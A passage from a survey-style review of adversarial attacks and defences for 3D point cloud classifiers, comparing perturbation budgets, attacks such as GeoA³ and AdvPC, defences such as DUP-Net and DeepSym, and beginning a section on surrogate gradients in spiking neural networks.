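The spike and the inflation are the same size in the ℓ2 norm. The inflation is ten times as large as the spike in Chamfer distance, but only a tenth as large in Hausdorff distance. A Chamfer limit of 0.01 would allow the spike and rule out the inflation, while a Hausdorff limit of 0.1 would do the opposite.

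Definitions of Chamfer distance also vary between papers. Xiang and colleagues square each gap before averaging, which gives 0.0009 for both changes, so their version doesn't distinguish them either. If every moved point stays closest to its own original, squared Chamfer distance equals the squared ℓ2 size of the change divided by the number of points.

The formulas above measure distance only from the attacked cloud to the original. If an attacker removes half the points, every remaining point still coincides with an original one, so both distances are zero. They are also zero if the attacker moves all the points onto a single original point, which destroys the shape. A two-way distance avoids this by also measuring from each original point to the attacked cloud.

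### Moving and adding points

Xiang and colleagues adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack, which sets no limit on the size of a change but penalises large changes and searches for the smallest one that works. They took 25 test objects from each of ten classes and tried to make PointNet misclassify each object as each of the nine other classes, 2,250 combinations in all.

Attacks that moved points succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 size of 0.30. That size could mean that all 1,024 points moved equally, by less than 0.01 each, or that a single point moved by 0.30.

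They added points by placing copies on top of existing points that had survived PointNet's max pooling, then using the optimiser to shift the copies. A copy that barely moved did not count as an addition. This attack also succeeded every time. It added 88 points on average with Hausdorff distance as the penalty and 51 with Chamfer distance. The Chamfer version left more obvious outliers, as expected from a measure that averages a large gap with many small ones.

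In a harder version, the attacker could add only compact clusters. One cluster produced the chosen label in 78.8% of cases, and three in 99.3%. Three miniature aeroplanes hovering near the object worked in 97.3% of cases. These additions are plainly visible. Xiang and colleagues defended them by arguing that people might not find them suspicious, which is a different standard from a small norm. They left open how anyone could add scattered points to a real object.

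They did not allow the attacker to remove points, because the cloud might then no longer cover the object. Other researchers have studied removal, and they usually rank points by their influence on the prediction and drop the highest-ranked. In *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) argued that removal is the weakest of the three kinds of attack, since it gives the optimiser the least to adjust, and that it is more useful for finding which points a classifier relies on.

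### Gradient attacks and the object's surface

Liu, Yu and Su (2019) used a method closer to PGD in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*. They ran ten gradient steps and compared three ways of limiting the change.

- A limit on each coordinate, as in FGSM, confines every point to a small cube. With only the gradient's signs to go by, a point can move in just a few directions.
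- A limit on each point's displacement, set at 0.05, confines it to a small ball and lets it move in any direction.
- A limit on the ℓ2 size of the whole change, set at 1, lets the attack concentrate movement on a few points and so create outliers.

On PointNet, attacks succeeded 88.1% of the time under the per-point limit and 90.1% under the whole-cloud limit. In preliminary tests, the three had similar success rates, though they changed how the clouds looked.

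They then added a projection designed for 3D objects. ModelNet40 objects are meshes of flat triangles, so the attack can return each moved point to the triangle it came from, clipping it at the edges. This keeps the shape the same and changes only the spacing of the points on it. The attack's success rate on PointNet fell from 90.1% to 26.0%, and larger budgets raised it only to between 30% and 40%. Much of the remaining success came from classes that are hard to tell apart, such as chairs and stools. On 16 hand-picked classes with distinctive shapes, the projected attack caused errors on only 4.3% of the objects. Most of the vulnerability they had measured therefore came from points leaving the surface.

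Max pooling causes a separate problem for gradient attacks. If a point doesn't have the largest value in the cloud for any feature, its gradient is zero and the attack cannot move it at that step. Liu and colleagues suggested that this partly explains why deleting suspicious points works well as a defence, since the deletion exposes points that the attack never touched.

Liu, Yu and Su later relaxed their projection in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (2019), allowing points to move between triangles and to lie up to τ = 0.05 from the surface. This amounts to a Hausdorff limit measured from the surface instead of from the sampled points. After each of 20 gradient steps, the attack moved any point beyond the limit back to the permitted distance. It fooled PointNet on 89.8% of objects, compared with 26.0% for the strict projection. The new attack also ran for twice as many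 steps, so the increase cannot be attributed to the tolerance alone.

Their main proposal was to give up small changes and deform the object visibly. They tried three such "shape attacks":

- Perturbation resampling takes gradient steps with a total ℓ2 budget of 2. At each step, it estimates the new surface and spreads the 500 least influential points evenly over it.
- Adversarial sticks attach up to 100 thin rods to the surface, with each coordinate of a rod's length limited to 0.5. The Adam optimiser, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, chooses where they point.
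- Adversarial sinks place 30 movable points near the object, each of which drags the surrounding part of the cloud along with it. Adam has to choose only 90 numbers, three for each sink, instead of 3,072.

Sinks fooled PointNet on 99.9% of objects, resampling on 97.5% and sticks on 93.8%. All three held up better than earlier attacks when a defence deleted outlying points. On DGCNN, a classifier that links each point to its neighbours, sinks succeeded on every object, while an ordinary iterated gradient attack succeeded on 42.0%. The comparison favours sinks because the sink attack searches for its own trade-off between the size of the change and success. Liu and colleagues warned against comparing the two kinds of attack directly.

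### A fixed budget for every attack

By 2019 each attack had its own limit or penalty, which made success rates hard to compare. Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues argued in *AdvPC* (2019) for a fixed ℓ∞ budget and imposed it on their own attack and two earlier ones. They clipped the change to each coordinate after every Adam step, as PGD does with pixels. They ran 200 steps from each of two starting points, with budgets up to 0.75, and reported detailed results at 0.18 and 0.45.

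Their own attack, AdvPC, is designed to transfer between classifiers. It uses an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a cloud and rebuilds it. An auto-encoder trained on clean clouds tends to turn an attacked cloud back into a natural-looking one. AdvPC searches for changes that fool the classifier both before and after this rebuilding, so the changes depend less on the quirks of one classifier. At ε = 0.18, it fooled PointNet on 98.8% of the 250 test clouds, while the older attacks succeeded on all of them. Averaged over budgets and pairs of classifiers, its examples transferred 24.9% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the attack of Xiang and colleagues.

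The older attack may have transferred even less than that. Hamdi and colleagues counted errors as a share of all attacked clouds. Clouds built to fool PointNet with the older attack caused a 6.8% error rate in DGCNN, which already misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered clouds. If the attacked clouds included some that DGCNN got wrong anyway, the attack added only about 0.5 percentage points. AdvPC caused a 22.4% error rate in the same test.

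A shared budget makes such comparisons fairer, but these budgets are too large for ranking white-box attacks. Hamdi and colleagues chose 0.18 because attacks on DGCNN, the most resistant of their four classifiers, had reached their maximum success at that budget. Objects are at most 2 units across, so a budget of 0.18 lets every point move along each axis by up to 9% of that maximum width.

### Curvature and what people notice

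Wen and colleagues questioned whether a norm could describe small changes to a shape. The textures in a photograph hide faint noise. A point cloud has no texture or shading, so people judge it mainly by its outline, and a single stray point stands out.

Their attack, GeoA³, combines three penalties. Two-way squared Chamfer distance keeps the clouds close overall, and squared Hausdorff distance discourages outliers. The third penalty compares the local curvature around each attacked point p with the curvature around the nearest original point. For the curvature at p, they take its 16 nearest neighbours q and compute

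κ(p) = average over q of | ⟨ (q − p)/‖q − p‖, n ⟩ |

where n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the surface. On a flat patch, every neighbour lies sideways from p, so κ is 0. If the attacker lifts p by 0.05 and its neighbours are 0.05 away along the surface, each of them now lies 45 degrees below it and κ rises to about 0.71. If the attacker lifts the whole patch by 0.05, κ stays at 0. The penalty therefore discourages spikes and leaves smooth shifts alone.

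GeoA³ minimised the total with Adam over 500 steps and used a binary search to set the overall weight of the penalties. It reached the chosen label every time, as did the attack of Xiang and colleagues. In 1,500 comparisons, 128 online participants judged the GeoA³ cloud closer to the original than the older attack's cloud 82% of the time. Its changes are therefore less noticeable than the older attack's, but people might still notice them.

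Of the three penalties, Hausdorff distance mattered most. Wen and colleagues scored each attacked cloud by its roughest spot, with lower scores meaning smoother. The score was 0.097 with all three, 0.102 without Chamfer distance, 0.106 without curvature and 0.159 without Hausdorff distance.

They also tested whether the attack had changed the object or only the list of points, by reconstructing a surface from each attacked cloud and sampling new points from it. Even a version of GeoA³ designed to survive this resampling fooled PointNet only 19.7% of the time and DGCNN only 8.2%. A cloud that fools a classifier may therefore describe an object that would not fool it, so the attack may fail if the attacker has to build the object instead of editing the data.

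### Surfaces, skeletons and topology

Tang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, returned to the idea that people notice points leaving the surface more than points moving along it. They trained a network to estimate the direction from any position back to the surface. Their attack takes its first direction from an iterated gradient method and then bends it towards the surface, more strongly for points that have moved further. They set each attack to reach a 100% success rate, with no fixed budget, and then measured how much it had changed the clouds. The results below are for PointNet on ModelNet40.

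| Attack | Chamfer (×10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff (×10⁻²) | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.155 | 5.025 | 0.981 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 6.115 | 4.372 | 0.863 |
| GeoA³ | 4.646 | 0.497 | 1.307 |
| Point-to-surface field | 1.110 | 0.358 | 0.366 |

The new attack made the smallest changes by all three measures, but the order of the others depends on the measure. GeoA³ has the largest ℓ2 size, a third larger than PGD's, but a Hausdorff distance only a tenth of PGD's. The Hausdorff distances are probably squared, which would make the gap in actual length about threefold. An ℓ2 budget of 1.1 would exclude a typical GeoA³ cloud but allow a typical PGD cloud, even though the PGD clouds have conspicuous outliers.

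Skeleton-based attacks change a cloud indirectly. In *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe each object by 128 spheres that fill its interior. An auto-encoder converts the cloud into the spheres' centres, radii and some extra features, then rebuilds the cloud by generating eight points per sphere. Their attack, MAT-Adv, changes this description step by step, while penalising the Chamfer distance between the clouds and the size of the change to the description. At each step, it switches off the changes to a random selection of spheres so that the attack does not depend on just a few. They report better transfer than earlier attacks, including AdvPC. But the rebuilt cloud differs somewhat from the original even with no attack, so part of its distance from the original is reconstruction error.

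The most recent of these attacks targets topology, meaning features such as separate parts, loops and cavities. *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) measures topology with persistent homology, which connects points at increasing distances and records when each feature appears and disappears. The handle of a mug, for instance, produces a loop with a long lifetime, meaning that it lasts over a long range of distances. The attack first shortens the lifetimes of the strongest features and then encourages new ones, while other terms in its loss promote misclassification and keep the surface smooth.

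The attack uses PGD with a standard perturbation set, in which each point may move by at most ε in any direction. Nampoothiry and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% on three data sets against PointNet and DGCNN. These results do not establish their hypothesis that the classifiers rely on topology, because the loss also contains the Carlini–Wagner term, which alone fooled PointNet every time in earlier work.

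### Which budgets are comparable

The table converts the fixed budgets into common units, assuming 1,024 points scaled to a ball of radius 1.

| Attack | Limit | Furthest one point can move | Largest possible ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, gradient attack | 0.05 per point | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, gradient attack | ℓ2 of 1 for the whole cloud | 1 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, resampling | ℓ2 of 2 for the gradient steps | 2, before resampling | 2, before resampling |
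| AdvPC | 0.18 per coordinate | 0.31 | 10 |
| AdvPC | 0.45 per coordinate | 0.78 | 25 |

AdvPC's smaller budget lets a point move by 0.18 along all three axes at once, so its total displacement can exceed 0.18. A limit on each coordinate therefore depends on the object's orientation, unlike a limit on each point's total displacement.

Every change within 0.05 per point is also allowed at 0.18 per coordinate, so a classifier that resists all changes within the 0.18 limit also resists all those within the 0.05 limit. But neither 0.18 per coordinate nor an ℓ2 size of 1 includes every change the other allows, because the first can move the whole cloud a long way and the second can move a single point right across the object. MAT-Adv's experiments also use a budget of 0.18, but this is the same limit as AdvPC's only if both limit each coordinate and match the points in the same way.

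Attacks are safest to compare within one paper that runs them all under the same limit, as AdvPC does. Penalty-based attacks have no fixed limit, so papers report the average size of their successful changes, which is hard to compare across papers. Xiang and colleagues reported an average ℓ2 size of 0.30 for their attack on PointNet. When Tang and colleagues ran it for their comparison of surface attacks, they measured 0.86, although they accepted any wrong label, which should have required a smaller change. Papers can also describe the same limit differently. Wen and colleagues wrote that Xiang and colleagues had limited each point's displacement, but the formula in the original paper sums over the whole cloud.

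### Replacing the perturbation set

One possible reply to these difficulties is to replace the norm ball with a set S defined by a distance that suits point clouds. The min-max objective would not have to change, since it works with any S. But PGD also has to find the nearest allowed cloud after every step, so this reply is useful in practice only if someone can compute that projection.

For the limits in the table it is easy. The attack clips each coordinate, shortens each point's displacement, or scales down the whole change.

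One-way Hausdorff and Chamfer limits also have exact projections, because each point's distance to its nearest original point depends only on that point's position and shrinks fastest when the point moves straight toward that original. Under a Hausdorff limit τ, the attack pulls every point farther than τ from its nearest original back to distance τ. Under an unsquared Chamfer limit, it shortens all the distances by the same amount, stopping at zero, until their average meets the limit. With a Chamfer limit of 0.002, the spike in the earlier example would shrink from 0.3 to 0.2, and the inflation from 0.03 to 0.002.

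The Hausdorff set can have gaps, though. If 1,024 points lie evenly on a sphere of radius 1, neighbours are about 0.12 apart. With τ = 0.05, the allowed regions around them do not touch, so a point cannot move gradually from one to the next. The relaxed projection of Liu and colleagues closes the gaps by measuring from the surface, but this requires a mesh. ModelNet40 supplies one, but for a scan of a real scene the attacker has to estimate it. Searching for the nearest triangle also made the attack so slow that Liu and colleagues ran it for only 20 steps, compared with 100 for their plain gradient attack.

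Two-way distances are harder to handle because every original point must also have an attacked point nearby. Moving one point can break this condition for another part of the cloud, so the attack can no longer treat the points separately. A limit on curvature ties each point to its neighbours in a similar way. GeoA³ uses penalties for both. The point-to-surface field replaces projection with a learned pull that brings points closer to the surface but does not guarantee that they reach it. MAT-Adv searches only among clouds that its decoder can produce, much as Athalye and colleagues searched only among images that a defence would leave unchanged. Topo-ADV keeps its projection simple by putting topology in the loss and leaving S as a set of small balls.

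A tester can still compute robust accuracy from a penalty-based attack by counting the clouds for which the smallest successful change found exceeds the budget. But the attack balances success against size instead of searching for the worst cloud inside S, and a cloud counts as robust whenever the attack fails to shrink the change enough to fit the budget. The sets with exact projections avoid this problem, but the one-way sets allow changes that no one would call small, such as moving all 1,024 points to one spot.

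## Point clouds: defences and the scores they report, 2019–2026

Liu and colleagues concluded in 2019 that point clouds and the networks that process them are "inherently more robust" than images and image networks, even though their own attacks fooled an undefended PointNet about 90% of the time. They meant mainly that point clouds are easier to defend. Clean points lie at fairly regular distances from their neighbours, so misplaced ones stand out, and a defence can delete them without destroying the shape. Liu and colleagues also counted the zero gradients that max-pooling produces as a form of protection.

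### What max-pooling hides

Suppose a cloud has three points and PointNet computes two features for each, of which max-pooling keeps only the largest values.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| Pooled value | 5 | 4 |

Point A sets the first pooled value, 5, and point B sets the second, 4. A tiny movement of C changes neither, so the gradient for C is zero and a PGD step leaves C where it is. Suppose high pooled values lead to a wrong label, and the attack moves A and B until the pooled values are 9 and 8. If A and B end up away from their neighbours, a defence can recognise and delete them. C alone then gives pooled values of 3 and 3, much closer to the original 5 and 4.

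C may soon receive a gradient, though. If the attack has to lower the first pooled value, it moves A until A's feature drops below 3. C then has the largest value and starts to move. An attack with a random start also shifts every point before it computes any gradient.

Liu and colleagues tested simple defences on a PointNet with 16 easily distinguished classes. An iterated gradient attack with an ℓ2 limit on the whole cloud caused errors on 74.2% of objects. Deleting the 100 points with the largest gradients reduced this to 19.9%, and deleting outliers reduced it to 16.2%. Adversarial training reduced it only to 37.1%, but it used a single-step attack, which was already known to be a poor choice for training image networks. The attacks followed the classifier's gradient and ignored the deletion step, so these results are weak evidence of how well deletion works against an attacker who knows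 about it.

### Breaking DUP-Net

DUP-Net, a 2019 defence, combines outlier removal with a network that fills in the gaps. It first computes each point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours, and deletes the point if

dᵢ ≥ μ + 1.1·σ

where dᵢ is that average, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the averages over the whole cloud. If μ is 0.04 and σ is 0.01, the cut-off is 0.051. A second network, PU-Net, then generates a denser cloud from the remaining points and passes it to the classifier. The deletion should remove adversarial points, and the upsampling should bring the rest closer to a natural surface.

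Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, found a way to attack the whole pipeline. PU-Net is differentiable, so gradients pass through it. The deletion step is not differentiable, but an attacker can observe which points remain, treat that selection as fixed for the current attack iteration, and compute the gradient through those points. This is close to the backward-pass approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used on image defences.

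Sun and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 250 objects, first against the classifier alone and then against more and more of the defence. The table gives accuracy and, in the last column, the average ℓ2 size of the changes.

| Attack aimed at | PointNet | PointNet with PU-Net | Full DUP-Net | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
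| PointNet with PU-Net | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

DUP-Net's designers had tested it only against an attack that targets PointNet without the defence, and under that attack it keeps 84.5% accuracy. DUP-Net did force the attacker to make changes about twice as large, but Sun and colleagues judged the altered point clouds almost indistinguishable to the eye.

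Even with a limit of just 0.01 per coordinate, 200-step PGD reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%, slightly below the 7.1% it left on the undefended PointNet. A likely reason is that ℓ∞ PGD moves nearly every point a little and so produces few of the outliers that DUP-Net removes.

Sun and colleagues also broke GvG-PointNet++, a 2020 defence that predicts the object's centre from each local part of the cloud and discards the features of any part whose prediction is too far off. Its designers had attacked only the classification loss, and the discarding step blocked some of that loss's gradient. Sun and colleagues attacked the centre predictions instead, which made the network discard the features it needed. At a budget of 0.05 per coordinate, accuracy fell to 0.0%, compared with 5.4% when the classification loss was attacked. At 0.01, accuracy was 17.9% under the attack on centre predictions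 and 30.6% under the attack on the classification loss.

### Adversarial training and the pooling layer

With both defences broken, Sun and colleagues turned to PGD training on ModelNet40. They let the attack change each coordinate by at most 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. They used seven PGD steps in training and 200 in testing, starting every run at a random point within that limit. They chose 0.05 because people could still recognise the altered objects, and noted that nobody had measured how much distortion people tolerate in a point cloud.

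The ordinary PointNet released with DUP-Net kept 1.3% accuracy under 200-step PGD at this budget, while an adversarially trained PointNet with max-pooling kept 16.1%. Sun and colleagues traced part of the remaining weakness to the pooling layer. For each feature, max-pooling sends the training gradient to only one of 1,024 points, so the network learns nothing from the other 1,023 values. Liu and colleagues had counted this property as protection, but it makes adversarial training less effective.

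Their replacement, DeepSym, sorts a feature's values from largest to smallest and feeds them into a small five-layer network, which returns one number. Sorting makes the result independent of the order of the points in the file. In the three-point example, the values of feature 1 become 5, 3, 2, and max-pooling returns 5. If the network only took a weighted sum with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it would return 3.8, and all three points would receive a gradient. DeepSym can learn to imitate max-pooling by putting all the weight on the first value.

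These are the results for PointNet with different pooling layers, all trained with seven PGD steps.

| Pooling | Clean objects | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| SoftPool, an earlier sorting method | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Median pooling did badly because it slowed the attack. Seven attack steps were too few to find damaging examples during training, so the network learned from weak ones. Even 200 steps were too few for a reliable test. In a related experiment, the median network's accuracy was still falling after 1,000 steps, while the other networks had mostly levelled off by 200.

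Sun and colleagues then varied the number of training steps and also used ModelNet10, a smaller dataset with ten classes. All the scores below are under 200-step PGD at 0.05.

| Data set | PGD steps in training | Max-pooling | DeepSym |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 7 | 16.1% | 33.6% |
| ModelNet40 | 20 | 18.5% | 47.0% |
| ModelNet10 | 1 | 27.3% | 45.2% |

Increasing the attack steps used in training from seven to 20 added 13.4 points with DeepSym but only 2.4 with max-pooling, which supports the idea that max-pooling prevents a model from learning much of what it could from a stronger attack. The ModelNet10 scores are not directly comparable with the others, because an attacker has fewer wrong labels to aim for when there are only ten classes.

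The evidence covers a narrow range of networks. DeepSym improved on the standard pooling layer in two other simple architectures, by about 5 points in DeepSets and about 6 in DSS. Sun and colleagues left out DGCNN and PointNet++, arguing that operations such as nearest-neighbour search have no useful derivative and would make adversarial training ineffective.

The cross-checks with other attacks provide some evidence against gradient masking. Three black-box attacks with 2,000 queries per object left DeepSym at 72% to 73%, well above its PGD score, as expected if its gradients were informative. But the results also depend heavily on an attack's settings. The basic iterative method, with the same budget and 200 steps as PGD, left DeepSym at 52.5%, almost 19 points above the PGD result. The two attacks differ only in their starting point and step size. PGD moved by a tenth of the budget at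 each step, while the basic iterative method moved by a two-hundredth, so the latter could reach the edge of the allowed set only if the gradient's sign never changed.

### The 2023 benchmark

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, tried to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. They generated all the adversarial clouds for their leaderboard on a separate PointNet, then tested them on eight kinds of network trained on ModelNet40, so the attacker knows neither the target network's weights nor its defence. Nine of the eleven attacks move points by at most 0.16 per coordinate. The other two add 100 points or remove 200.

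They compared three kinds of defence. The first removes outliers, as DUP-Net does. The second, IF-Defense, from 2020, reconstructs the object's surface and samples new points from it. The third, their own proposal, is hybrid training, which trains the network on a mixture of clouds with added, removed and moved points. They also combined all three.

| Defence | Average accuracy | PointNet under PGD |
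|---|---|---|
| none | 67.06% | 34.32% |
| outlier removal | 75.19% | 42.10% |
| IF-Defense | 78.4% | 44.89% |
| hybrid training | 79.35% | 80.15% |
| all three | 83.45% | 76.70% |

PGD had the highest average success rate, at 51.84%, while the point-moving attack of Xiang and colleagues, listed in the benchmark as Perturb, had the lowest, at 12.49%. Ji and colleagues found that the least noticeable attacks tended to transfer poorly. An attack like Perturb may do so because the smallest change that fools one network is not enough to fool another.

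The averages are high partly because they include many weak attacks. Undefended networks averaged 67.06% but scored only between 9.81% and 34.32% under PGD, and an attacker would choose PGD. Hybrid training also had an advantage because it trained on three of the test attacks (PGD, point removal and point addition), with larger budgets than in the test.

The leaderboard also appears to contain a copying error, which would make the 79.35% average for hybrid training unreliable. For four of the eight networks, the hybrid-training scores under two attacks, KNN and AdvPC, match the IF-Defense scores to two decimal places. On the same four networks, accuracy under PGD is between 39% and 54%, compared with 77% to 81% on the others.

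Ji and colleagues argued that real attackers rarely have a model's weights, which is a fair reason to measure transfer. But, as with DUP-Net, a high score against attacks that ignore the defence does not show that the defence would withstand an attacker who studied it.

### PGD compared with other attacks, 2025–2026

*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that trains a small set of extra parameters to imitate the features of an image model, a text model and a stronger 3D model. In one ablation, the baseline without these parameters scored 70.99% on clean ModelNet40 objects and 63.82% under PGD, but 0.00% under two other attacks, Perturb and AdvPC. Testing with PGD alone would have made this undefended network look fairly robust.

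In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) obtained almost the opposite ranking on an undefended PointNet. They used IFGM, an iterated form of FGSM very similar to PGD. The table shows these results beside the transfer results of the 2023 benchmark.

| Work | Undefended network | Clean | PGD or IFGM | Perturb | AdvPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | baseline | 70.99% | 63.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
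| Huang and colleagues | PointNet | 86.2% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 17.6% |
| Ji and colleagues | PointNet | 87.64% | 34.32% | 85.58% | 76.94% |

The networks and the attacker's access differ, but a complete reversal is hard to explain by the quality of the optimisers alone. Budgets and step counts might help explain it, but Gu and colleagues state neither and refer instead to the default parameters of the code released with IF-Defense. Their paper therefore does not show whether PGD searched badly or had a smaller budget.

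Other results in their paper make it unlikely that the baseline truly resisted PGD. Perturb and AdvPC also follow gradients, so the baseline's gradients must have been usable. The version of PGD that Gu and colleagues used was also evidently mild. In the same suite of attacks, it lowered the accuracy of an ordinary PointNet++ only from 92.06% to 89.79%, whereas 20 steps of ℓ∞ PGD in *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) lowered an undefended PointNet++ from 91.25% to 11.55%.

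Gu and colleagues' PGD may also have been a different attack under the same name. They attribute it to Liu and colleagues, whose work they describe as taking the surface's tangent planes into account. If the attack returned each point to the object's surface, the changes it could make were much more limited. In the 2019 experiments, that restriction cut the success rate of an iterated attack on PointNet++ from 96.4% to 24.5%.

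The full method of Gu and colleagues scored 89.14% under PGD, but this is less impressive because the attack was weak and lowered the undefended baseline by only 7 points. They had also trained the method on a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked clouds. Under AdvPC it scored 39.99%, compared with 32.62% for standard adversarial training. Their "white-box" results for IF-Defense are also doubtful. Accuracy was 63.37% under Perturb and 62.93% with no attack, as would be expected if the attack had ignored the reconstruction step.

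Alonso and colleagues showed how much the choice of norm can change the result of the same attack. Twenty steps of PGD left an undefended PointNet with 80.02% accuracy under an ℓ2 limit and 11.35% under an ℓ∞ limit. Their adversarial training used an ℓ2 budget of 0.05. If that budget applied to the whole cloud and they also used 0.05 in both tests, the ℓ∞ test allowed much larger changes. With 2,048 points, moving every coordinate by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 size of about 3.9, which is 78 times the ℓ2 budget.

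A good PGD score also does not carry over to attacks that add points. Of five undefended architectures, CurveNet, a network that groups points along curves, had the highest accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD (63.90%) but the lowest when the attacker could add 100 points (0.41%). Adversarial training with ℓ2 PGD raised these scores to 75.61% and 2.23%.

Alonso and colleagues' method, MAPR, uses no adversarial examples. It gives the network extra information about local curvature and point density, and penalises it for changing its prediction when the object is slightly rotated or jittered. It improved accuracy on ModelNet40 by 20 points, averaged over five architectures and eight attacks. However, on all five MAPR networks, a transfer attack built on other models lowered accuracy more than white-box ℓ∞ PGD did. With PointNet++, for example, accuracy was 47.53% under the transfer attack and 61.79% under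 PGD. Unless the transfer attack had a larger budget, this is a warning sign on Carlini and colleagues' checklist that the white-box attack missed adversarial examples it should have found.

Similar caution applies to the gains in 3D-ANC. Huang and colleagues replaced PointNet's final layer with a fixed set of class directions spread as far apart as possible, and trained the features to line up with them. This change alone raised accuracy under IFGM from 1.6% to 78.5%. The full method, which also lets the directions rotate together and pushes similar classes apart, reached 80.2%. The improvement may be real, but an attack designed for the new layer would be a more convincing test. The image defence that replaced softmax cross-entropy also looked strong until Croce and Hein attacked it with a different loss.

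Huang and colleagues also got uneven results from standard adversarial training. It raised DGCNN's accuracy under IFGM from 0.0% to 22.7%, but lowered it under AdvPC from 4.3% to 2.5%. It also lowered PointNet's average accuracy over five attacks from 39.5% to 25.3%. These results are compatible with the gains that Sun and colleagues measured, because Sun and colleagues tested mainly with the kind of attack they had trained on.

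A shared leaderboard with adaptive attacks could resolve some of these disagreements. The 2023 benchmark does not allow adaptive attacks because its rules keep the defence secret from the attacker, and for the comparisons in the 2025 and 2026 papers, each group assembled its own set of attacks. RobustBench has an easier task with images because it can fix one norm and one budget and still cover most proposed defences. A point-cloud version would need separate limits for moving, adding and removing points, and would have to let entrants submit attacks written for a particular defence.

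## Spiking networks: when the gradient is an approximation, 2019–2026

The usual ℓ∞ budgets apply unchanged to spiking neural networks that classify ordinary images, so deciding how to limit the attacker is easier than it was for point clouds. The main difficulty is getting a useful gradient. The units of a spiking network send binary spikes over a series of time steps, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every spike unchanged. The true gradient is then zero, so PGD needs an approximation. Since 2019, better approximations have made the same kinds of network look much less robust.

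### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Engineers are interested in spiking networks mainly because they can save energy. On suitable chips, a silent neuron triggers no further computation, and a spike requires an addition instead of a multiplication. Most of the networks in this research use the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, which accumulates its input in a quantity called the membrane potential, u:

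u[t] = λ · u[t−1] · (1 − s[t−1]) + I[t]

s[t] = 1 if u[t] ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Here I[t] is the weighted sum of the spikes from the previous layer at time step t, plus a constant. The leak factor λ is between 0 and 1, θ is the firing threshold, and s[t] is the neuron's output. After a spike, the factor 1 − s[t−1] resets the potential to zero. When λ = 1, the potential does not leak, and the unit is an integrate-and-fire neuron.

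Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and the neuron receives a constant input of 0.6. Its potential is 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, when it fires and resets, so it fires every third step. An input of 0.65 gives 0.65, 0.975 and 1.14, so the neuron still fires every third step. Every constant input between about 0.572 and 0.666 produces the same spikes. Just above that range, the neuron fires every second step.

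The output is therefore flat almost everywhere, with jumps. The derivative of s with respect to u is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold.

The image can enter the network in two ways. Direct coding presents the same pixel values at every time step. Poisson coding turns each pixel into random spikes, so a pixel with value 0.7 produces a spike in about 70% of the time steps. Most of the networks below use direct coding with between 4 and 16 time steps.

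### Surrogate gradients and backpropagation through time

Training a spiking network runs into the same missing derivative as attacking one, and researchers solved the problem for training first. They replace the derivative with a smooth function g, called a surrogate gradient, in the backward pass only, as in the backward-pass approximation of Athalye and colleagues. The function peaks at the threshold and falls away on both sides.

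Because a spike can affect later time steps, the gradient also has to pass backwards through time. Backpropagation through time treats the network at each time step as a separate copy and connects the copies. In the version in Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, the gradient for a spike in layer l has two parts:

∂L/∂sˡ[t] = ∂L/∂sˡ⁺¹[t] · g(uˡ⁺¹[t]) · ∂uˡ⁺¹[t]/∂sˡ[t] + ∂L/∂sˡ[t+1] · g(uˡ[t+1]) · ∂uˡ[t+1]/∂sˡ[t]

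The first part covers the spike's effect on the next layer at the same time step. The second covers its effect on the same neuron one step later, since a spike resets the potential. Both parts contain g, so the gradient is multiplied by g again each time it passes through a neuron.

One common choice for g is the Gaussian curve:

g(u) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp( −(u − θ)² / (2σ²) )

Changing the width σ greatly changes the gradient but not the network's predictions. The table shows g for a threshold of 1.

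| Membrane potential | Width 0.1 | Width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0013 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 0.79 |

With a width of 0.1, the neuron at 0.95 counts about 2,600 times as much as the neuron at 0.6, which almost vanishes from the gradient. With a width of 0.5, the neuron at 0.95 counts only 1.4 times as much, although it needs a change of just 0.05 to fire and the other needs 0.4. A narrow surrogate is closer to the real step function but leaves most neurons out of the gradient. Widening it brings them all in but exaggerates the influence of those that are unlikely to change.

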